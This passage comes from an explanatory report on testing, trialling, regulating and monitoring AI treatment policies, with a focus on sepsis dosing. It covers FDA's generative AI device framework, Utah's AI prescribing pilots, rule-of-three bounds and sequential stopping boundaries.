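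With natural timing, the two algorithms designed to improve on recorded care clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. With four-hour intervals, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than they did with natural timing. Fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved on the two-hour and four-hour data, so it didn't reveal the failure. Its predictions were fairly accurate on data with natural timing.

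The result is a serious warning for sepsis research, since an evaluation on four-hour data can repeat the errors that distorted the policy's training. However, the size of the effect may differ in real patients. The random timing in the simulation did not depend on the patient's condition, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse, and the virtual patients had far fewer measurements than real intensive care patients.

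Diabetes researchers also have an FDA-accepted simulator, whereas Festor and colleagues note that sepsis has no high-performance equivalent. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that builds simulated patients from clinical records. Its sepsis version tracks six measurements and three treatments. Simple equations describe the patient's physiology, and a neural network learns to correct them from the data. Unlike earlier benchmarks such as ICU-Sepsis and EpiCare, *MedGym* lets policies act at irregular times. It reports treatment effectiveness separately from safety, which it measures by lactate.

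Researchers can use MedGym to compare fixed timing with flexible timing, or a policy for all patients with a policy for one patient. Both choices affected performance in MedGym's experiments. Testing on simulated patients left out of training can also reveal that a policy works for only a few patients.

But each model learns from a single patient's records, so its response to a dose that patient never received is an extrapolation. The random part of the simulation follows a bell curve that widens with time, so it is unlikely to produce sudden events such as a bleed or a blocked infusion line. If none of 30,000 simulated patients had serious harm, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the rate of serious harm in the simulator, but that limit would not apply to a hospital.

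### Is the uncertainty score calibrated?

A trust margin needs its own test. If the software predicts a probability, such as the chance that lactate will exceed 4 mmol/L at the next check, the developer can group new patients by predicted risk and compare that risk with how often the event occurred in each group. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should have lactate above 4 mmol/L at that check. For a policy that predicts quantiles of the return, about a quarter of actual returns should fall below the predicted 25% quantile.

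Variance scores can be tested similarly. Suppose the model reports an aleatoric variance of 267 and an epistemic variance of 100 for a group of patients. The squared difference between predicted and actual return should average about 367. If it averages 900, the model is overconfident. This tests only the total variance, because one outcome per patient isn't enough to separate error due to chance from error due to the model.

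For deferral, it matters most that patients with higher epistemic uncertainty also have larger prediction errors. The developer can check this by sorting patients into ten equal groups by uncertainty and seeing whether errors grow from the least uncertain group to the most uncertain. If they don't, the policy defers cases more or less at random, and a stricter threshold only adds to clinicians' work.

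All these tests are limited to treatments that patients received. When the policy recommends a dose that the clinician didn't give, there is no outcome to compare with the prediction. Most testable cases are therefore ones where the policy agrees with common practice, and its uncertainty there should be low anyway.

The problem is worse for rare states. To measure a 10% risk to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, a developer needs about 860 independent cases. Very low blood pressure occurred in about 3% of the AI Clinician's decisions, so finding 860 such cases would take nearly 29,000 decisions. If the policy is highly uncertain in only one in twenty of those cases, finding 860 highly uncertain ones would take about 580,000 decisions, more than twice as many as in Gottesman and colleagues' cohort. High epistemic uncertainty is supposed to mean that data are scarce, so a trust margin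 is hardest to test on the cases it is meant to catch.

Distribution shift can also make a well-calibrated model inaccurate. A new hospital might treat patients later in their illness, so that patients with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 18%. If their measurements resemble the training data, the uncertainty score may not rise. A developer can test for this weakness by leaving a whole hospital, or all patients with kidney failure, out of training and then running the software on them. The score should be higher for these patients, and the software should hand more of them over to clinicians. Passing this test is encouraging, but the next shift may be of a kind the developer did not test.

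### Silent trials

In a *silent trial*, the policy runs on live patient data, but nobody treating the patients sees its recommendations. This can reveal problems that don't show up in old records, such as late laboratory results, disconnected monitors and irregular timing. The developer can fix the thresholds before the trial, then count hazardous recommendations, measure how often the policy would hand over to a clinician, and repeat the calibration tests on current patients.

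The trial can validate a limit on recommendations. Validating the invented limit from the first section, at most 2% hazardous recommendations when blood pressure is very low, would require 149 independent cases with no hazard. If one sepsis patient in five has such a reading, and each patient counts once, the hospital must follow about 745 patients. A unit with 300 sepsis patients a year would need two and a half years, so several hospitals would have to take part.

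Clinicians can also judge the recommendations without acting on them. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) describes a pilot in which three intensive care consultants did this. One score measured how closely a dose matched the consultant's preference, and another measured whether it was clinically acceptable. Separate scores are sensible because a policy meant to improve care must sometimes depart from doctors' preferred doses. Three raters are far too few to set a threshold, as the researchers acknowledge. A dose that looks acceptable can also still be harmful.

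A silent trial can't show how the policy affects patients. The policy makes each recommendation for a patient whose condition results from the clinicians' treatment, so the trial tests individual doses but not the sequence the policy would give. It also doesn't measure whether clinicians would follow the advice.

### Trials that treat patients

Very few learned treatment policies have been tested prospectively in people. Of the 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 in Frost and colleagues' review, 45 relied only on retrospective evaluation, two used a simulator, and three were prospective tests in people. None of these three concerned sepsis. One was a proof-of-concept trial of glucose control in type 2 diabetes, one tested controllers for brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease, and one was a pilot study of a digital programme for incontinence after prostate surgery. Early trials like these can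 show that a system works in practice and may improve a short-term measure, but they are not designed to rule out rare harm.

A randomised trial deals with hidden confounding because chance, not the doctor's judgement, decides which patients are treated with the policy's help. The number of patients needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between death rates p₁ and p₂, is roughly:

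> n = 7.84 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial needs about 3,550 patients in each group to detect a fall in mortality from 30% to 27%. If the fall from 6.32% to 1.38% estimated by Yan and colleagues were real, about 235 in each group would be enough. That is a small trial by the standards of intensive care research, which is a good reason to run it before relying on the estimate.

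In a trial of advice, doctors who see the policy's recommendations for some patients may start treating the others the same way, which hides any difference between the groups. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole intensive care units, but patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes, so the trial needs more of them. With 100 patients per unit and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the number needed to detect the smaller improvement rises from 7,100 to about 21,000.

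The trial tests the policy together with its trust margin. If the hospital later loosens the threshold, clinicians will see recommendations that the trial withheld, and the result may no longer apply. To test the threshold itself, researchers could randomize cases close to it, either showing the recommendation or leaving the decision to the clinician. This would measure how a stricter or looser threshold affects patients, and it is easiest to justify where nobody knows which option is better.

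Even a large trial leaves the rates of rare harms uncertain. If none of the 3,550 patients in the policy's group suffered a particular harm, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 in 1,200 on its rate. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, most of the evidence would have to come from patients treated after release.

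## Can monitoring after release make up for uncertainty before it?

US regulators have not settled how much of the evidence about a treatment policy can wait until after its release. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, quoted by Innolitics, the FDA considers whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Utah has already made a similar tradeoff, with AI systems that prescribe drugs while doctors check their decisions less and less.

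### What FDA is considering

FDA's discussion paper is not guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for these approaches. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed years later.

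The paper's risk grid combines a function's independence with the consequences of an error. Crowell lists four levels of independence, and the last column below shows where treatment policies might fall.

| Position | What the software does | Possible treatment policy |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Gives information, such as a heart risk score | A forecast of a patient's lactate |
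| Informational, action-directing | Urges a specific action, such as going to an emergency department | A recommended vasopressor dose |
| Action-taking, supervised | Acts under a clinician's supervision | A prescription that a doctor approves first |
| Action-taking, autonomous | Acts alone | A prescription that goes straight to the pharmacy |

Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks lower on the consequences axis than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the software acts equally independently in both cases. Advice can also rank high. One of the FDA's examples is advice on adjusting basal insulin, the long-acting background dose.

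Before release, a device would go through two stages of testing. The first, benchmarking, runs the finished product through large sets of non-clinical test cases. Innolitics lists ten proposed elements, one of which covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians. False confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. Under another element, refusing too often would also count as a failure, so a device could not pass by deferring every case to clinicians. Together, these two elements come close to testing a trust margin, though someone would still have to set the passing scores.

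The second stage, clinical confirmation, has five options, from least to most rigorous: a test on past patients' data, a silent trial, sessions with actors playing patients, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and a prospective study. The FDA might not require a prospective study for every device.

After release, the manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks against thresholds set in advance, have clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for declining performance. FDA is considering more of this monitoring because it doubts that the usual tests on a representative sample are practical for devices with such a wide range of inputs and outputs (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). This argument is weaker for sepsis dosing than for a chatbot, because a policy limited to 25 dose combinations has far fewer possible outputs.

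### How doctors and industry replied

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and their advice varied widely. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because they consider developers best equipped to evaluate their own products. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight.

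The providers have a point about testing, but monitoring also depends on hospitals. A developer can see which dose its software recommended, but the hospital's records show whether the patient received that dose and what happened next. MedTech Dive reports that the paper makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring while leaving a possible role for clinicians, hospitals and payers. If nobody requires hospitals to share outcomes, a manufacturer could meet its duty and still miss most of the harm.

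The main business reply, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the grid's two axes but finds no consistent basis for placing a device on either. The Chamber asks for objective criteria with worked examples, and for tests of specific clinical tasks instead of a general claim of "competency". It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage manufacturers to base designs on categories instead of actual risk. The rules for decision software already create that incentive, since a developer can change a product's legal status by showing three doses instead of one.

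Innolitics argues most strongly for accepting more uncertainty before release. It says a premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring covers the patients who use the product and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to such companies and has lobbied FDA for this change since 2024, but its argument about unpredicted failures is sound. However, monitoring finds a failure by counting patients the failure has already affected.

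Coleman (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI devices that lacked validation were more likely to be recalled. Companies that skip validation may be careless in other ways too, so the study doesn't prove that validation would have prevented the recalls.

Past experience gives two reasons to doubt that the trade would work as described. First, Lenz notes that FDA's benefit-risk guidance already allowed data gathered after release to settle some questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option. Second, companies can't reasonably ask for lighter testing in return for monitoring if they also resist the monitoring. In an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, which drew more than 100 comments, device companies opposed new requirements, while patients asked for stronger reporting after release, according to MedTech Dive.

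### Utah's three prescribing pilots

Utah can suspend some licensing rules for a company for 12 months while the state collects evidence. Doctronic's agreement, described in the first section, covers prescription renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce compares it with a second agreement, for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that since October the AI of a third company, Nolla Health, has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments.

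| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Start acne treatment |
| Doctor approves each case first | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews each case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | Random sample | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |

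Only Legion's terms include a published numerical limit. Its AI must agree with doctors in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. However, the limits apply to the observed rate and don't specify a confidence level. Four disagreements in 250 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%, and nine in 1,000 with up to about 1.6%. An AI with a true rate of 3% would pass the first stage about one time in eight.

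Agreement is also a poor measure of safety when most requests are harmless. If doctors would refuse 8 of every 1,000 renewals, software that approved everything would match their decisions 99.2% of the time and could pass both stages without stopping any unsafe renewals. Legion's AI has separate rules that send patients to a clinician for suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy and other warning signs, but the agreement rate would barely change if those rules failed. A better limit would be a minimum share of unsafe requests that the AI must catch.

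Doctronic's draft agreement lets either the company or the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but it sets no error rate or other threshold at which the state must do so. The company's monthly reports give agreement with doctors separately for approved and refused renewals. The company must also report any harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who goes to hospital may never tell the company.

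The strongest figure in Doctronic's favour, the company's statement that its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time, predates the pilot (Deseret News, 2026). In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The board wanted the pilot "immediately suspended", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the state declined to suspend the pilot and that a doctor was still reviewing every decision.

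That was a fair answer about that month's patients, but it says little about the later stages, when prescriptions go out before any review. More than three months after the agreement of 6 January, the pilot was still in its first stage, which shows how slowly evidence can arrive. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that nobody could yet describe the safety and effectiveness of such renewals with confidence.

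### What 100 or 500 clean reviews show

Suppose doctors find no errors in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 prescriptions reviewed with no errors found, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. These results are useful for an acne cream, where most errors are mild and reversible, but far from enough for a potentially fatal drug.

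Patients 101 to 500 receive their prescriptions before a doctor checks them, so the second stage makes the estimate of the error rate more precise by exposing these patients to the remaining risk. If the true rate were 3%, the highest still plausible after 100 reviews without an error, about 12 of those 400 patients would get a wrong prescription.

Reviewers also miss some errors. In the simulated intensive care ward described earlier, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations. If Nolla's reviewers caught the same share of errors, 500 clean reviews would support a limit of about 0.7% instead of 0.6%. A company could measure its reviewers' catch rate by adding deliberately wrong prescriptions to their queue.

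Whether cases are counted in total or by drug class can change the result much more. Healthesystems describes Doctronic's first stage as 250 patients in total, but Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes it as 250 renewals for each drug class, followed by a random sample of about 10%. If 250 clean renewals are spread evenly over ten drug classes, each class has only 25, and the upper limit for any one class is about 11%. With 250 in every class, it is 1.2%. With a single total, most of the renewals checked would be for popular drugs, which are unlikely to be the most dangerous.

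### Harms that a prescription review misses

If an AI and the doctor reviewing its prescription see the same incomplete record, they can agree and both be wrong. According to Utah's memorandum, Doctronic can rely on a record of the drugs that pharmacies have supplied. That record lacks laboratory results, blood pressure readings and doctors' notes. It wouldn't show that a patient's kidneys are failing, that blood pressure has fallen too low on the current dose, or that a specialist stopped the drug last month.

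Other harms begin after the review, such as an allergic reaction or a bleed. Reviewers also can't count problems that a visit would have found, such as a suspicious mole on a patient who asked only about acne. To detect these harms, the team running a pilot would need to contact patients some weeks later or link the pilot's data to hospital records, ideally with a comparison group of patients who saw a doctor.

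The memorandum considers requiring access to the patient's full health record but recommends a weaker rule, under which Doctronic must encourage patients to share the record or book a free video appointment, and must note the reason if they decline. The argument for the weaker rule is somewhat persuasive. By the state's figures, about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and pharmacists there can already give emergency refills using only their own records. The memorandum also counts missed medication as a harm, citing an estimate that it causes 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

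Two of the memorandum's reasons are weaker. One is that doctors check every renewal in the first stage, but that protection ends after 250 patients. The other is that the list of permitted drugs already excludes those for which a full record matters most, but the memorandum also proposes new safeguards for drugs still on the list. Patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots would need current laboratory results and a doctor's visit at about day 90. Those on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The memorandum would also remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list.

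These proposals limit harm without first measuring how often it occurs. A required blood test can catch a failing kidney in one patient, whereas tracking the error rate would reveal the problem only after it had affected many.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

Testing weekly samples makes a false alarm more likely than running a single test. Suppose a company tests each week's prescriptions for evidence that the error rate is above 1%, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if the software is sound, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Testing all the data collected so far, instead of each week's separately, lowers this chance, but it still grows with each test. For a standard two-sided test, it rises from 5% with one test to about 14% with five and 19% with ten.

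False alarms might lead a hospital to switch off a good policy, or teach its staff to ignore warnings. The remedy is a *stopping boundary*, a stricter standard of evidence that accounts for repeated testing. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% false-alarm risk by the number of tests, so each of 52 weekly tests gets about 0.1%. This keeps the overall risk within 5%, but it is slow to detect real problems and requires choosing the number of tests in advance.

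Another version works for any number of looks. The company chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 1%, and an unacceptable one, such as 3%. It then keeps a running score:

> score = errors × ln(0.03/0.01) + correct prescriptions × ln(0.97/0.99)

Each error adds about 1.10 to the score, because errors are three times as likely at the unacceptable rate. Each correct prescription subtracts about 0.02. The alarm sounds when the score reaches ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0. If the true error rate is 1% or lower, the chance that the alarm ever sounds is at most 5%, even if someone checks the score after every prescription for years.

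| Errors found | Alarm if they occur within the first |
|---|---|
| 3 | 17 prescriptions |
| 4 | 72 prescriptions |
| 5 | 127 prescriptions |
| 6 | 182 prescriptions |
| 10 | 401 prescriptions |

If the true rate is 3%, the alarm sounds after roughly 260 reviewed prescriptions on average, which takes 13 weeks at 20 reviews a week. A service that issues 500 prescriptions a week would make about 195 errors in that time, compared with 65 at the acceptable rate. Reviewing 100 a week would bring the alarm forward to the third week, after about 40 errors. Sample size is therefore part of the safety margin, and an agreement that requires only "a weekly sample" does not fix that margin.

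The score is slow to detect a problem if the software starts well and gets worse later. After 1,000 reviews with ten errors, it stands at about −9, so it has to rise 12 points instead of 3 to trigger an alarm, which takes more than 900 further reviews. A common correction resets the score to zero whenever it turns negative. With this reset, a false alarm will eventually happen, so the designer chooses how often to tolerate one. If the boundary is set at 6.9, false alarms are on average at least about 1,000 reviewed prescriptions apart, and detecting a jump in the error rate to 3% takes roughly 500 reviews.

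### When the outcome takes months

All these figures assume that a reviewer can recognise an error within days. For sepsis, death is the most important outcome, and many patients die whatever the treatment. Suppose 30% mortality is acceptable and a faulty policy raises it to 33%. Detecting the change with the same kind of score and the same 5% limit on false alarms would take about 1,400 patients. A unit with 300 sepsis patients a year would need nearly five years to treat that many, and the faulty policy would cause more than 40 extra deaths in that time.

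Ten such hospitals could pool their data and reach 1,400 patients in under six months. But if the measure is survival at 90 days, the last patient's outcome won't be known for another three months. By then the hospitals would have treated about 740 more patients under the faulty policy, adding about 22 extra deaths.

The delay can also hide the problem or exaggerate it. If the hospitals count every recent patient who is still alive as a survivor, mortality looks too low, because some will die before day 90. Counting only patients whose outcome is settled makes mortality look too high, because deaths are known at once but survival takes 90 days to confirm. The hospitals avoid both errors by adding each patient to the score only on day 90.

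Mortality can also change because the patients change. A bad influenza season could raise it even if the policy stayed the same. The hospitals can adjust for how ill patients are on arrival, but only as far as the records capture it. A stronger design would keep assigning some patients or units at random to usual care after release and compare them with the rest, since influenza would affect both groups.

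Tracking hazardous doses gives faster warning because software can identify them the same day. If their rate among patients with very low blood pressure rose from 2% to 5%, the score would need about 200 independent cases to detect the change. If one in five sepsis patients had blood pressure that low, a single unit would take more than three years to see that many cases, while ten hospitals together would take about four months. This monitoring detects only the hazards that someone has defined, so it should count deaths too.

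The trade FDA describes is therefore much easier to defend for acne than for sepsis. Most acne treatments do little harm before the next check, and an online service can collect hundreds of cases quickly. A sepsis policy can kill a patient within hours, and no single hospital sees enough sepsis patients to notice a moderate increase in deaths. Monitoring can supplement a randomised trial of such a policy, but using it to replace the trial would be dangerous.

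### Updating a policy within agreed limits

Monitoring is of little use if the developer can't fix the problems it reveals. A significant change to a device may need a new application to FDA. A manufacturer can avoid this by describing in advance, in a *predetermined change control plan*, which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and later changes within the plan need no new submission. According to Covington, FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them.

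An invented plan for a sepsis policy might read as follows:

The developer may retrain the policy up to five times on new records from the three hospitals, but may not add drugs, change the dose levels or loosen the trust margin. Before each release, the developer must test the new version on new patients and show, at 99% confidence, that at most 2% of its recommendations for patients with very low blood pressure are hazardous. If the version fails, the hospitals keep the old one.

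The confidence level is 99% so that the total chance of a false pass over five updates is at most 5%. The developer needs new patients because a version tuned on old test cases can do well on those cases without being safer. The ban on loosening the trust margin stops the developer from showing more doses without a separate test.

The plan also restricts how often a developer can update the policy. Showing with 99% confidence that hazards occur in no more than 2% of cases requires 228 independent cases with no hazard. If each hospital has 60 suitable patients a year, the three together need about 15 months to collect enough cases for each update. A developer who wants to retrain every six months would have to recruit more hospitals or accept weaker evidence.

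Plans of this kind work less well when someone else controls the change. A prescribing system may depend on a language model from another company, which can update it without asking. Arnold & Porter reports that FDA wants advice on how manufacturers should detect such updates. A manufacturer can negotiate a contract that guarantees advance notice or a fixed version. Innolitics has proposed rerunning the same performance test every night, which would catch a sudden change quickly. But if the system's answers vary between runs, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would give about 18 false alarms over 365 nights without a stopping boundary.

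Every update also weakens the evidence collected so far. If doctors find no errors in 500 prescriptions but the company releases a new version after every 100, they have checked only 100 prescriptions from each version. The upper limit on the current version's error rate is then 3%, unless the company can show that the updates did not change how the system prescribes.
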